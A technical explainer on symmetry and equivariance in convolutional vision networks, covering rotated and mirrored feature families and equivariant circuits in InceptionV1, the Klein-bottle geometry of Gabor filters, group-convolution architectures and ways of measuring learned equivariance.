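Doubling a pattern's size twice enlarges it fourfold, and halving its size undoes a doubling. Changes of scale therefore form a group, which is infinite because repeated enlargement never returns the pattern to its starting size. Some patterns are also symmetric under scaling, such as a perfect corner between two straight lines, which looks the same at every magnification. A curve is not, because enlarging it changes its radius.

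Copies at different scales usually appear in different layers. Olah and colleagues found circle detectors of many sizes, with larger ones in later layers. Curve detectors occur in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. The widest receptive fields in the first three are 19, 59 and 91 pixels. If the curves grow in proportion to these fields, the largest curves in those three layers are less than five times the size of the smallest.

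Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120, cyan at 180 and blue at 240, so changing every hue by the same angle rotates the wheel. Colour centre-surround units respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. The network has versions of these units for different hues, related by rotating the wheel. Turning the image does not change the pattern each one detects. Olah and colleagues found these units as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

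In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right mirror pairs become common. Examples include detectors for dog snouts, S-curves and a person beside an animal. A likely reason is that a dog in a photograph may face left or right but is seldom upside down. The group here has two elements, the identity and reflection, so a snout in profile has two versions, while a symmetrical face seen from the front has one because reflection leaves it unchanged.

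### Colour contrast and the torus

Colour-contrast units can differ in both hue and rotation, so two angles describe each one: the hue *h* on one side, and the direction α of that side. A unit might respond to red on the left and cyan on the right. Turning the pattern by 180 degrees puts cyan on the left and red on the right. Replacing each hue with its opposite has exactly the same result, so

(*h* + 180°, α) = (*h*, α + 180°)

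Making both changes therefore restores the original pattern. The 16 hues and 16 directions give 256 combinations, but the stabilizer has two elements, so there are only 128 different units.

The identity also determines the shape of the space of all such units. The pairs (*h*, α) form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because *h* and α vary independently and each returns to its start after 360 degrees. The identity merges each point of this torus with the point 180 degrees away in both directions. The result is another torus, whose two angles are the sum *s* = *h* + α and the difference *d* = *h* − α. Adding 180 degrees to both *h* and α raises *s* by 360 degrees and leaves *d* unchanged, so both angles stay the same. Exactly two pairs (*h*, α) give the same *s* and *d*, and they describe the same unit, so *s* and *d* together label every unit once.

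### Gabor filters and the Klein bottle

For a Gabor filter with fixed wavelength and window, the two angles are the orientation θ and the phase ψ. In the formula for the filter, adding 180 degrees to θ changes the signs of *x*′ and *y*′. The window stays the same because it contains only their squares. The grating becomes cos(−2π*x*′/λ + ψ), which equals cos(2π*x*′/λ − ψ) because a cosine is the same for an angle and its negative. Therefore

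(θ + 180°, ψ) = (θ, −ψ)

With 16 orientations and 16 phases, there are again 128 different filters among 256 combinations. They form nine families of rotated copies. At phase 0, the filter has a bright stripe in the centre and looks the same after a half-turn, so its family has 8 members. The filter at phase 180 has a dark stripe in the centre and also looks the same after a half-turn, so its family has 8 members too. The other 14 phases form 7 pairs, such as 90 and −90, and each pair gives a family of 16. The total is 8 + 8 + 7 × 16 = 128.

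*The functional architecture of the early vision and neurogeometric models* (2022) rotates, scales and shifts two "mother" filters to produce all the other filters in its model. One is symmetric and based on a cosine, and the other is antisymmetric and based on a sine. The model starts with both because rotation can't turn a central stripe into an edge.

Values of θ from 0 to 180 degrees cover the whole space, since larger values repeat the same filters. The phase returns to its start after 360 degrees, so the filters form a tube with orientation running along its length. The filter with phase ψ at the far end is the same as the filter with phase −ψ at the near end. The ends therefore join with their phases in opposite order, which makes the surface a Klein bottle. A Klein bottle cannot fit into three dimensions without passing through itself. For colour contrast, the ends join in the same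 order with a 180-degree shift, and the surface is a torus because the shift doesn't change its shape.

Adding 90 degrees to the hue is well defined for any colour-contrast unit, but adding 90 degrees to the phase of a Gabor filter is ambiguous. Vertical stripes with a bright centre can be labelled (0°, 0°) or (180°, 0°), where the first number is the orientation and the second is the phase. Adding 90 degrees to the phase gives an edge with its bright side on the left under the first label and on the right under the second. This happens because a phase shift moves the stripes forward, and a symmetric set of stripes has no forward direction. Rotations and phase shifts therefore act as a group on the labels, but not on the filters themselves.

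Beketov and Snopov (2026), in *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors*, use a simpler formula that gives the same surface:

*F* = sin θ₂ · *t* + cos θ₂ · (2*t*² − 1), where *t* = *x* cos θ₁ + *y* sin θ₁

On a 3×3 grid with *x* and *y* equal to −1, 0 or 1, setting θ₁ = 0° and θ₂ = 90° makes every row −1, 0, 1, which is the toy edge filter. Setting θ₂ = 180° instead makes every row −1, 1, −1, and subtracting the average gives two thirds of the toy stripe filter, −1, 2, −1. So θ₂ acts as a phase that gradually changes an edge into a stripe. Adding 180° to θ₁ reverses the sign of *t*, and reversing the sign of θ₂ cancels the effect.

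Beketov and Snopov checked the shape by generating 500 random filters from the formula and treating each as a point in nine-dimensional space. They used persistent homology, which connects points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records which loops and enclosed hollows last. They found two loops and one hollow when counting with arithmetic modulo 2, but only one loop and no hollow modulo 3. A torus would give two loops and one hollow both times. This confirms the geometry of the formula but does not involve a trained network.

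Neuroscientists considered the same surface much earlier. Swindale (1996), in *Visual cortex*, used it to discuss how the cerebral cortex organises its maps. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex encodes densely sampled stimulus rotations* mentions studies that instead recovered a torus from the activity of the primary visual cortex while animals viewed drifting gratings. The movement may explain the difference. A half-turn reverses the direction of a drifting grating, so the two labels that describe one stationary grating describe two different drifting ones.

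### The same surface in photographs

The Klein bottle also describes common high-contrast patches of 3×3 pixels in photographs, as Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2007) found in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*. They used about 8 million patches from roughly 5,000 greyscale photographs taken around Groningen in the Netherlands, according to *From Loops to Klein Bottles*.

*Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson, 2018) describes how the researchers subtracted the average brightness from each patch and rescaled all patches to the same contrast. To find the most common patches, they measured the distance from each patch to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and kept the 30 percent with the shortest distances. With *k* = 300, these patches formed a circle of gradients from dark to bright at every angle. With *k* = 15, which measures crowding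 more locally, two more circles appeared, each crossing the original circle at two points.

In terms of Gabor filters, the phase on the original circle stays at an edge while the orientation varies. On each additional circle, the orientation stays vertical or horizontal while the phase varies from an edge to a bright stripe, the opposite edge and a dark stripe. Each additional circle therefore crosses the original circle at two edges. When the researchers included less common patches, stripes at other angles filled in the rest of the Klein bottle.

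This may explain why networks learn such filters, but it describes only the most common high-contrast patches. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson applied the same kind of analysis to the 3×3 weights of trained networks. They trained a small network on handwritten digits 100 times and found the circle of edges in its first-layer weights. In a network trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the first layer had all three circles. The weights followed these circles, which lie on the Klein bottle, but did not cover the whole surface.

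Some later filters do not lie on the Klein bottle. In VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson found "bullseye" spots and crossed lines. A spot has one version under rotation and a symmetrical cross has four, while every Gabor filter in the family has eight or sixteen. *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the circle of edges was the dominant structure in layers 2 to 12 of the same network, but that layers 5, 6, 8, 11, 12 and 13 contained patches with no counterpart on the Klein bottle. Both analyses kept only the most common filters, so they may have missed rarer types.

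Engineers can also build this geometry into a network. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes convolutional layers that use fixed filters sampled from the circle or the Klein bottle instead of learned ones.

### Features with coined names

Researchers invented or borrowed names for many features in InceptionV1. A divot detector responds to a sharp curve that sticks out. An evolute detector responds to several curves that face away from a central point. Cammarata and colleagues use "combed edge" for a line with several shorter lines sticking out at right angles, and "concentric curves" for arcs with the same orientation and increasing radii.

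Such names are easier to understand as a template and a transformation. An evolute is made of the arcs around a circle, each turned 180 degrees in place. Concentric curves are copies of one arc at several scales in the same pattern. The detectors in a divot family respond to a protruding curve at a series of angles, so someone who understands one member knows what to expect from the others.

Writing down the transformation can also reveal an ambiguity in the feature's name. A combed edge has 16 rotated versions if its teeth stick out on one side only, but 8 if they stick out equally on both sides. Predicting the size of the family therefore requires knowing which pattern the neurons prefer.

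The template still needs a description, and one template may not be enough. Gorton's automatic method grouped divots with corners, and the shapes in that group ranged continuously from rounded to angular. Rotation accounts for their different directions but not their different shapes.

The names come from a catalogue of all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers. Olah and his colleagues compiled it by studying feature visualizations, dataset examples and weights. They spent months on some neurons and a few minutes on many others. They suspect that some families are real, but call many others categories of convenience or say they have little confidence in them. They also ask whether a better classification exists.

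Their caution matters more in later layers. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalogue, reports that 85 percent of the first-layer filters belong to two groups, while mixed3b has more than a dozen groups. The two groups are Gabor filters and colour-contrast units, whose members we can describe with a few angles and a scale. Many mixed3b neurons have no simple description. Some seem to be an intermediate step in detecting animal parts but still respond to much else, so putting them in a named family does not mean that a known transformation connects them.

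### Where the group description breaks down

A family is strictly equivariant only if every transformation in the group turns each of its features into another that the network has. Real families often fail this requirement. Olah and colleagues describe the ten curve detectors as approximately equivariant to ten rotations, but the detectors are unevenly spaced, so turning one by 36 degrees may give a curve that no neuron is tuned to. The rotations still act on the ideal curves, but they don't permute the neurons exactly.

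Even with perfect spacing, the network's feature families would have different rotation groups. Ten curve detectors would be 36 degrees apart and fifteen high-low frequency detectors 24 degrees apart, so only the five rotations by multiples of 72 degrees would map both families onto themselves.

Scale has a different problem because the pixel grid limits the smallest patterns and the image size limits the largest. Curve detectors in mixed3b respond most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Doubling this twice gives a radius of 240 pixels, and a full circle with that radius would be more than twice as wide as the 224-pixel input. An ideal curve can be doubled in size indefinitely, but after a few doublings the network has no corresponding feature.

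Some changes cannot be undone, so they do not belong to any group. Removing the colour from a red patch and a green patch of equal brightness gives the same grey, so the original hue cannot be recovered. Blurring cannot be undone either, because it can turn different fine textures into the same smooth surface. InceptionV1 has units that compare colour with black and white, and rotating the colour wheel cannot turn one of these into an ordinary colour-contrast unit.

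The loosest variations in the catalogue include dog-head detectors for short and long snouts, and versions of the same feature for humans and dogs. Olah and colleagues say that people would not usually call these equivariance, but that they seem to be essentially the same thing. These variations resemble equivariance in that most of the pattern stays the same while one property changes. But there is no general rule for lengthening the snout in an arbitrary photograph, and it is unclear what repeated lengthening should produce.

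Swapping humans and dogs satisfies the formal definition of a group, since swapping twice restores the original, but this is weak evidence of symmetry because the same is true of any two features. A left-right reflection has a definite effect on every image, including images that contain neither feature, so researchers can use it to predict how each detector should respond to images not used to define the pair. To make a similar case for humans and dogs, they would have to show that other parts of the network change in a matching way, for example that the connections to the two features have the same structure.

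## Circuits whose weights rotate with the feature

If two curve detectors are copies of one detector at different angles, the weights into one should be the weights into the other, rotated by the difference between the angles. Olah and colleagues call a set of connections with this property an equivariant circuit. Weights are a useful check on a proposed family of rotated detectors because they do not depend on which images a researcher showed the network.

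### The weight rule

Suppose an earlier layer has one feature at several angles φ, and a later layer has another feature at angles θ. Let *a*(φ, *p*) be the response of the earlier feature at angle φ and position *p*. The later feature at angle θ and position *q* computes

*b*(θ, *q*) = ReLU(Σ *W*(θ, φ, *r*) · *a*(φ, *q* + *r*) + bias)

The sum runs over all angles φ and all offsets *r* within the filter, and *W*(θ, φ, *r*) is the weight for each combination.

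Now turn the image clockwise by α around position *q*. If the earlier layer is equivariant, its response at angle φ and offset *r* becomes the old response at angle φ − α and offset *R*₋α*r*, where *R*₋α turns an offset back by α. The later feature's sum becomes

Σ *W*(θ, φ, *r*) · *a*(φ − α, *q* + *R*₋α*r*)

For the later layer to be equivariant as well, this has to equal the old sum for the later feature at angle θ − α. Renaming φ − α as φ and *R*₋α*r* as *r* puts both sums in terms of the same activations. They agree for every input if

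*W*(θ, φ + α, *R*α*r*) = *W*(θ − α, φ, *r*)

In other words, turning both features and the offset by the same angle leaves the weight unchanged. Turning all three back by θ gives

*W*(θ, φ, *r*) = *w*(φ − θ, *R*₋θ*r*)

where *w* contains the weights into the later feature at angle 0. For example, take the later feature at 90 degrees and the earlier feature at 120 degrees, one position to the right. The weight between them equals the weight into the later feature at 0 degrees from the earlier feature at 30 degrees, one position up. The bias has to be the same at every θ, and the ReLU causes no trouble because it acts on each response separately.

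The rule guarantees equivariance, but a network could in principle be equivariant without following it. If some combinations of earlier activations never occur, different weights can give the same outputs on every real image.

In an equivariant circuit, the weight between two features stays the same when both are transformed. Olah and colleagues write this rule as *W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*)), where *T* is any transformation in the group. Convolution already imposes it for shifts, since the weight between two units depends only on their relative position. Olah and colleagues sort the circuits they found in InceptionV1 by whether the inputs, the outputs or both change when the image rotates.

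### Unoriented inputs, oriented outputs

An input without an orientation has no angle φ, so the rule reduces to *W*(θ, *r*) = *w*(*R*₋θ*r*). The later features all use the same inputs and differ only in the rotation of their weight grids. High-low frequency detectors, which InceptionV1 builds from a fine-texture factor and a coarse-texture factor, are the standard example. On a 3×3 grid, the fine-texture weights for a detector with its fine side on the left might be 1, 0, −1 in every row. A clockwise quarter-turn moves the 1s to the top row and the −1s to the bottom row, which gives the detector with its fine side on top.

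InceptionV1 builds another family in the same way, by combining a factor that responds to colour in general with one that responds to black and white. The resulting units detect a border with colour on one side and black and white on the other.

In the middle layers, the transformation can be a reflection. One unit responds to a human on the left of an animal, and its mirror twin responds to a human on the right. Human detectors excite each unit from the side where it looks for the human and inhibit it from the other side. Other input units, mainly dog detectors, have the opposite pattern, so swapping the human and dog detectors has about the same effect as mirroring the weights. This kind of matching change would support a symmetry between humans and dogs, although it covers only one small circuit.

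### Oriented inputs, unoriented outputs

When the output has no orientation, the weights don't depend on θ, and the rule becomes *W*(φ, *r*) = *u*(*R*₋φ*r*), where *u* is the grid of weights from the input feature at angle 0. This is the previous formula with the input's angle in place of the output's. Olah and colleagues point out that the weights form the same pattern as in the high-low circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped.

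One example combines green-purple colour-contrast units into a unit that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. The green side of the border always faces the centre, so to the left of the centre, green is on the border's right. A simplified version uses four contrast units, with green on the left, right, top or bottom, and four positions around the centre. Each contrast unit has a weight of 1 at the position where its green side faces the centre and −1 at the position on the opposite side of the centre.

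A green spot activates one matching unit at each of the four positions, and the sum is 4. A purple spot on green gives −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. A straight vertical border through the middle, with green on the left, activates the green-left unit only along the vertical centre line, where its weights are 0. Rotating any of these images by 90 degrees changes which contrast units respond but not the sum. Reversing all the signs gives the detector for a purple centre.

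The black-and-white versus colour units have a similar use. Soon after the network has built this oriented family, it combines the members into units that detect a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or a colour centre surrounded by black and white.

For rotationally invariant outputs, the weight depends on the input's distance from the centre and its angle relative to the direction from the centre. Two different detectors can therefore use the same inputs at different relative angles. InceptionV1 builds a small circle detector from early line-like complex Gabor detectors by giving positive weights to lines at right angles to the direction from the centre. Positive weights for lines that point along that direction produce a detector for diverging lines. Similarly, curve detectors that bulge outwards combine into a circle detector, and ones that bulge inwards combine into an evolute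 detector.

The curve pattern recurs at several scales. Small curves form a small circle detector in mixed3a, medium curves form an evolute detector in mixed3b, and large curves form both a circle and an evolute detector in mixed4a. The weights are similar each time, so this circuit is also approximately equivariant to scale.

A more elaborate circuit detects dog heads, where the transformation is again a reflection. Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads over three layers. Each pathway inhibits the other, and then both excite neurons that respond to heads facing either way. The regions of excitation extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases. The network could have learned a cruder detector for fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement, though some connections do bypass the two pathways.

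Editing the network gives causal evidence that it uses these orientations separately. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck makes the network misclassify animals that face right.

### Oriented inputs, oriented outputs

The full rule applies when both features have an angle. Hue is the easiest case because rotating the colour wheel moves no pixels. The weight between two colour centre-surround units depends on the difference between their hues, while the grid of offsets stays the same. In Olah and colleagues' example, the earlier unit with the same hue excites a later unit, and units with slightly different hues tend to inhibit it. Weights from very different hues are close to zero. Other units, such as those that respond to a whole range from yellow to red, have more complicated weights.

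Curves need both parts of the rule. Consider early and later curve detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Adding up each pair's weights over all offsets gives a 4×4 matrix:

| Later detector | Early 0° | Early 90° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | *s* | −1 | *s* |
| 90° | *s* | 1 | *s* | −1 |
| 180° | −1 | *s* | 1 | *s* |
| 270° | *s* | −1 | *s* | 1 |

The magnitudes are arbitrary, but the signs match InceptionV1, where same-angle weights excite and opposite-angle weights inhibit. Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, because each entry depends only on φ − θ. The two quarter-turn entries in a row both equal *s* because a curve is its own mirror image, and reflection swaps the early detectors on either side of it.

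The negative entries can remove the weak responses of earlier curve detectors to curves turned by 180 degrees. Suppose a curve at 0 degrees produces early responses of 1, 0, 0.4 and 0 in the detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The later detector at 0 degrees receives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the one at 180 degrees receives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which the ReLU sets to zero. If *s* is zero or negative, the other two detectors also output zero. Turning the curve by 90 degrees changes the early responses to 0, 1, 0, 0.4 and the later ones to 0, 0.6, 0, 0.

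The matrix leaves out where the weights are. In InceptionV1, each entry is a 5×5 grid, and the same-angle grid contains a curve of positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero ones. A later detector therefore looks for a piece of the right curve at each point along its length. On a 3×3 grid, a detector for an arc that bulges upwards might have these weights from the early detector at the same angle:

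| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For an arc that bulges to the right, the grid must also turn clockwise, which puts the 1s at the top, right and bottom. An arc through those three positions gives a sum of 3. If the network switched to the early detector for right-facing curves but kept the old grid, the same arc would give only 2, and the detector would respond most strongly to pieces of a right-facing curve arranged in the wrong shape.

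The grids for slightly different angles also fit this account. The right-hand part of an upward-bulging arc slopes down to the right, so an early detector turned slightly clockwise is better aligned with that part than with the left-hand part. Olah and colleagues report that the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the early detector is better aligned.

The circuit from colour-contrast units to line detectors is equivariant to rotation but invariant to hue. A horizontal line detector is excited by colour changes across the line and inhibited by colour changes along it, whatever the hues. Because colour-contrast units satisfy (*h* + 180°, α) = (*h*, α + 180°), a weight that does not depend on the hue *h* must also stay the same when α increases by 180 degrees. The line detector's response therefore does not depend on which side has which colour, as one would expect of a detector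 that looks the same after a half-turn.

### How typical are these examples?

The researchers chose the four curve detectors because their clean weights and evenly spaced angles make the pattern easy to see. The full family has ten detectors at uneven angles. The rule can still apply to them, since *w* depends on the difference between two angles, but a gap in the earlier layer removes some terms from the sum. The later detectors would then respond differently at different angles, even with ideal weights. Gorton found extra curve features that fill some of the gaps in mixed3b, so a circuit diagram with only the ten neurons also leaves out part of the circuit.

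The curve detectors also receive many smaller weights whose function Olah and colleagues do not know. The weights they show are expanded weights, which ignore a ReLU. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) calls his circuits a handful of examples and says there is a lot in the weights that researchers do not understand. The examples are good evidence that training can produce weights that approximately follow the rule, but they do not show what fraction of weights follow it.

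### A hand-written curve circuit

One way to test an explanation of a circuit is to use it to write the circuit from scratch. Chris Olah did this for the curve detectors with a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into the final curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape that the next layer detects.

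The weight rule makes such a program practical because rotating one pattern gives the weights for a whole family. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah wrote that the curve circuit had about 50,000 parameters and was the largest that anyone had reverse-engineered.

*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-written curve detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves and finds that they respond similarly. The researchers also tested the hand-written detectors inside InceptionV1. According to *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, setting the natural detectors to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3 percent, and replacing them with the hand-written ones recovered half of the loss. Olah avoided looking at the original model while first writing the replacement, so he could not simply have copied its weights.

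The hand-written circuit works only in greyscale, and it is less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture. This may explain some of the missing accuracy, but nobody has measured how much. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, describes the replacement as mostly recovering the original performance, which is too generous if it recovers only half. The list suggests adding colour and measuring how much more performance this recovers. It also suggests a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct.

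*Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* raises two further doubts about the accuracy test. The sample was small enough that much of the effect could be noise. Setting neurons to zero may also harm a network far more than training it without them would, because later layers are adapted to some activity there. If so, a replacement that got only a few crude statistics right might also recover half of the loss. Comparing the hand-written detectors with such a replacement would show whether it does.

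The commentary suggests replacing each neuron with any efficient function of the earlier neurons, instead of setting weights by hand in the original architecture. It also recommends repeatedly comparing the two versions and correcting the differences. This would probably recover more accuracy, but lose some of the value of writing the circuit without looking at the original. For now, the response to drawn curves is better evidence than the accuracy figure that the researchers understood how the weights detect curves.

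### Networks built to follow the rule

Engineers had built this rule into networks before anyone described it in InceptionV1. In 2011, James Bergstra, Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio made a sparse coding model from a single Gabor filter that they shifted, rotated and scaled. Later architectures extended the idea to hidden layers, where the inputs are oriented features.

Cohen and Welling do this with an operation called group convolution. Where ordinary convolution only shifts a filter, group convolution applies every transformation *g* in a group to it, and its output has one value for each *g*. After the first layer, the input also has one value for each transformation *h*, and the output is

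Σ *f*(*h*) · ψ(*g*⁻¹*h*)

where the sum runs over all *h* in the group, *f* is the input and ψ is the filter. The group they call *p4* contains all combinations of shifts and quarter-turns. Let *g* turn by θ and then shift to position *q*, and let *h* turn by φ and then shift to position *q* + *r*. Undoing the shift in *g* leaves the offset *r*, and undoing its turn leaves the angle φ − θ and the offset *R*₋θ*r*. The filter value is therefore ψ(φ − θ, *R*₋θ*r*), so ψ is the function *w* from the weight rule.

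In the first layer, the pixels have no orientation and only the offset matters, as in the high-low circuit. Each later filter has four output grids, one per orientation. Rotating the image by 90 degrees moves each grid to the next orientation and rotates the grid itself by 90 degrees. The four grids must share one bias for this to hold.

*Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*, by Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath, extends group convolution to any number of rotations. Their network has an input layer that produces oriented features, group convolutions that connect oriented features to one another, and an output layer that can combine all orientations into an unoriented result. These correspond to the three kinds of circuit in InceptionV1, but InceptionV1 mixes them throughout its early layers, while Weiler and colleagues combine the orientations only at the end. *Deep Rotation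 Equivariant Network* (2017) makes a similar division, with "cycle" layers that turn a rotation of the image into a cyclic reordering of the outputs and "isotonic" layers that preserve the order.

A network that uses more than four rotations has to interpolate its turned filters. *Learning to Convolve* (2019) traces errors in earlier rotation networks to the way they turned their filters. Equivariance requires a turned filter to have the same dot product with a turned image as the original filter had with the original image. Interpolation does not preserve dot products, because it blurs a thin stripe turned by 45 degrees but leaves one turned by 90 degrees sharp. The paper therefore has the network learn how to rotate its filters.

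Weiler and colleagues avoid interpolation by building each filter from patterns that repeat a whole number of times, *k*, around a circle. Turning such a pattern by θ only changes its phase by *k*θ. Their network was the first to exceed 99 percent accuracy on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and its results improved significantly when it used more than four orientations.

### A model with sixteen enforced rotations

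If InceptionV1 contains rotated families, a network forced to have such families might learn the same ones. Olah and colleagues tested this by training a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, with half of its neurons forced to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half forced to be invariant to rotation. They did not tune the model and describe its accuracy as "abysmal". In mixed3b, it still learned analogues of many large families from InceptionV1, including curve, boundary and divot detectors and detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction.

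Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful and fairly non-trivial prediction. The architecture produces 16 rotated versions of whatever it learns, so the rotated copies themselves are not evidence. But the network learned the templates in training, and they could have been shapes with no counterpart in InceptionV1. The appearance of curves and divots therefore suggests that the researchers had picked out useful patterns.

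The researchers matched the families by looking at visualizations, and they did not report how many InceptionV1 families were missing from the new model or how many of the new model's families had no counterpart in InceptionV1. They also knew which features they hoped to find. A stronger test would have people match the features without knowing which model each came from. It would also compare the weights, because similar curve detectors could be computed by quite different circuits.

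The poor accuracy weakens the result only somewhat, because the prediction was about features, not performance, and early features can form in a network that classifies badly. But it leaves open whether a network that classified well under the same constraint would keep these families. The accuracy may be poor because of a lack of tuning, or because the constraint does not suit deeper layers, where InceptionV1 has fewer rotated copies and more left-right mirror pairs. Olah and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the families that form naturally in each layer to decide which symmetries to build into it.

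In *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, Theodosis and Ba (2022) independently compared an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 with two networks that had enforced rotations, one in steps of 90 degrees and one in steps of 60. All three learned similar-looking filters in the first layer. Two of the ordinary network's filters appear to be rotated versions of each other, while the constrained networks produced the rotations automatically instead of learning each one from the data. This comparison is also visual, and it covers only edge-like filters, which were already the least disputed features. The 16-rotation model remains the more relevant test for curves, boundaries, divots and fur.

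## Measuring rotational equivariance in trained networks

The network with sixteen enforced rotations learned features that looked like InceptionV1's, but the researchers judged the match by eye. Other researchers have tried to measure how equivariant a whole layer is without identifying its features. They report results that seem to conflict, partly because they use "equivariant" for different properties.

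### Three meanings of learned equivariance

Let *f*(*x*) be the list of a layer's activations for an image *x*, and let *g* be a rotation.

| Claim | Formula | Effect of rotating the image |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) | the activations stay the same |
| Linear equivariance | *f*(*gx*) = *M* *f*(*x*) | one matrix *M*, the same for every image, gives the new activations |
| Exchange of roles | *f*(*gx*) = *P* *f*(*x*) | each neuron takes over another's activation, so *P* is a permutation |

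Invariance and exchange of roles are both special cases of linear equivariance. Under invariance, rotating the image applies the identity matrix to the responses, and under exchange of roles it applies a permutation matrix. The filters in the toy layer with four edge orientations exchange roles, since a quarter-turn only moves the responses one place along the list. The experiment that rotated photographs and recorded the curve detectors' responses looked for the same exchange.

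Some layers satisfy none of these claims. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, points out that no rule can predict the new activations from the old ones unless images that produce the same activations still do so after the transformation. Suppose the toy layer contained only the filter for a dark left side. A blank image and an edge with its dark side at the bottom would both give 0. After a clockwise quarter-turn, the blank image would still give 0, but the edge would give 2. No matrix can map 0 to both 0 and 2, so a family with missing members may not be equivariant in any sense.

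### Linear equivariance without rotated neurons

A layer can be linearly equivariant even if none of its neurons are rotated copies of each other. Suppose *f*(*gx*) = *P* *f*(*x*), and a second network stores the same information as *h*(*x*) = *Q* *f*(*x*), where *Q* is an invertible matrix that mixes the neurons. Then

*h*(*gx*) = *Q* *f*(*gx*) = *QP* *f*(*x*) = *QPQ*⁻¹ *h*(*x*)

The second network is also linearly equivariant, with the matrix *QPQ*⁻¹, but this matrix need not be a permutation.

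For example, suppose two edge detectors swap activations under a half-turn, from (2, 0) to (0, 2). If *Q* rotates the axes by 30 degrees, then *h*₁ = 0.87*f*₁ + 0.5*f*₂ and *h*₂ = −0.5*f*₁ + 0.87*f*₂. In these axes, the activations are (1.73, −1) before the half-turn and (1, 1.73) after it. The matrix that relates them has rows (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.87), so each activation after the half-turn is a mixture of both activations before it. A later layer can still compute the same outputs, because its weights can include *Q*⁻¹.

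The ReLU somewhat favors neurons exchanging roles when the image is rotated. It acts on each neuron separately, so permuting the activations before or after it gives the same result, which isn't true of most other matrices. Superposition works against this, since a network that stores more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

### Fitting the matrix in AlexNet

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tested linear equivariance by estimating the matrix from data. They gave AlexNet rotated photographs and inserted an extra layer after one of its convolutions, before the ReLU. This layer moved each position's activations to where they would be in the upright image, then recombined the channels with a small bank of linear filters. Lenc and Vedaldi trained only these filters, to make the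 unchanged later layers classify the rotated photographs correctly.

AlexNet misclassifies 43 percent of upright photographs and 75 percent of photographs turned by 90 degrees. The extra layer removed most of the difference:

| Extra layer after | Error at 90° | Approximately invariant channels |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 44% | 44% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 11% |
| Conv3 | 47% | 31% |
| Conv4 | 49% | 26% |
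| Conv5 | 53% | 22% |

A channel counted as invariant if replacing its row of the matrix with a scaled row of the identity did little harm to classification. Most channels failed this test for quarter-turns, so the low error depends on recombining channels. For left-right flips, which leave most objects looking natural, nearly all the Conv5 channels passed.

The classification errors don't show that the matrix reproduced the original activations. In a related test with upside-down photographs, Lenc and Vedaldi compared this training method with one that fits the activations directly. From Conv3 onwards, the direct method reproduced the activations more accurately but led to more classification errors.

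The direct method also gives some evidence about the exchange of roles between neurons. It limits how many old activations can contribute to each new one, and a pure exchange would need only one. Rotating an image by 180 degrees only permutes the entries of HOG, a hand-designed description that counts edge directions in small cells. The best limit was 5 for HOG and 25 for AlexNet, so AlexNet's early layers seem closer to linear equivariance than to a pure exchange.

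### Rotating by a very small angle

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured equivariance without fitting a matrix. They rotated the image by an angle *t*, ran the network, rotated the output back if it was a grid, and calculated how fast the result changed with *t* at *t* = 0. This rate is the Lie derivative, and it is zero if the function is equivariant. The local equivariance error is the square of this rate, averaged over images and outputs. If a rotation of 0.1 degrees lowered a class score from 5.00 to 4.98, the derivative would be −0.2 per degree, and its square, 0.04, would go into the average. Class scores have no grid to rotate back, so for them the measure tests invariance.

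The derivative obeys a chain rule, so the total for two layers is the second layer's derivative plus the first layer's derivative multiplied by the second layer's sensitivity to its input. Gruver and colleagues used this to divide the error among layers. Much of it came from aliasing, in which detail too fine for the grid appears as a false coarse pattern that doesn't move correctly with the image. Downsampling causes aliasing. ReLUs and similar functions also cause it because they create new high frequencies. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches.

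Across 410 pretrained models, the more accurate ones had lower errors for small rotations, shifts and shears. At equal accuracy, vision transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly. Both types had larger errors on images unlike their training data, such as medical scans. After further training on randomly rotated digits, a pretrained transformer misclassified 1.14 percent of such digits, compared with 2.28 percent for Cohen and Welling's network and 0.68 percent for a later rotation-equivariant one. A transformer can therefore learn to handle rotation from rotated training images, but this result does not show that it can do so from ordinary photographs.

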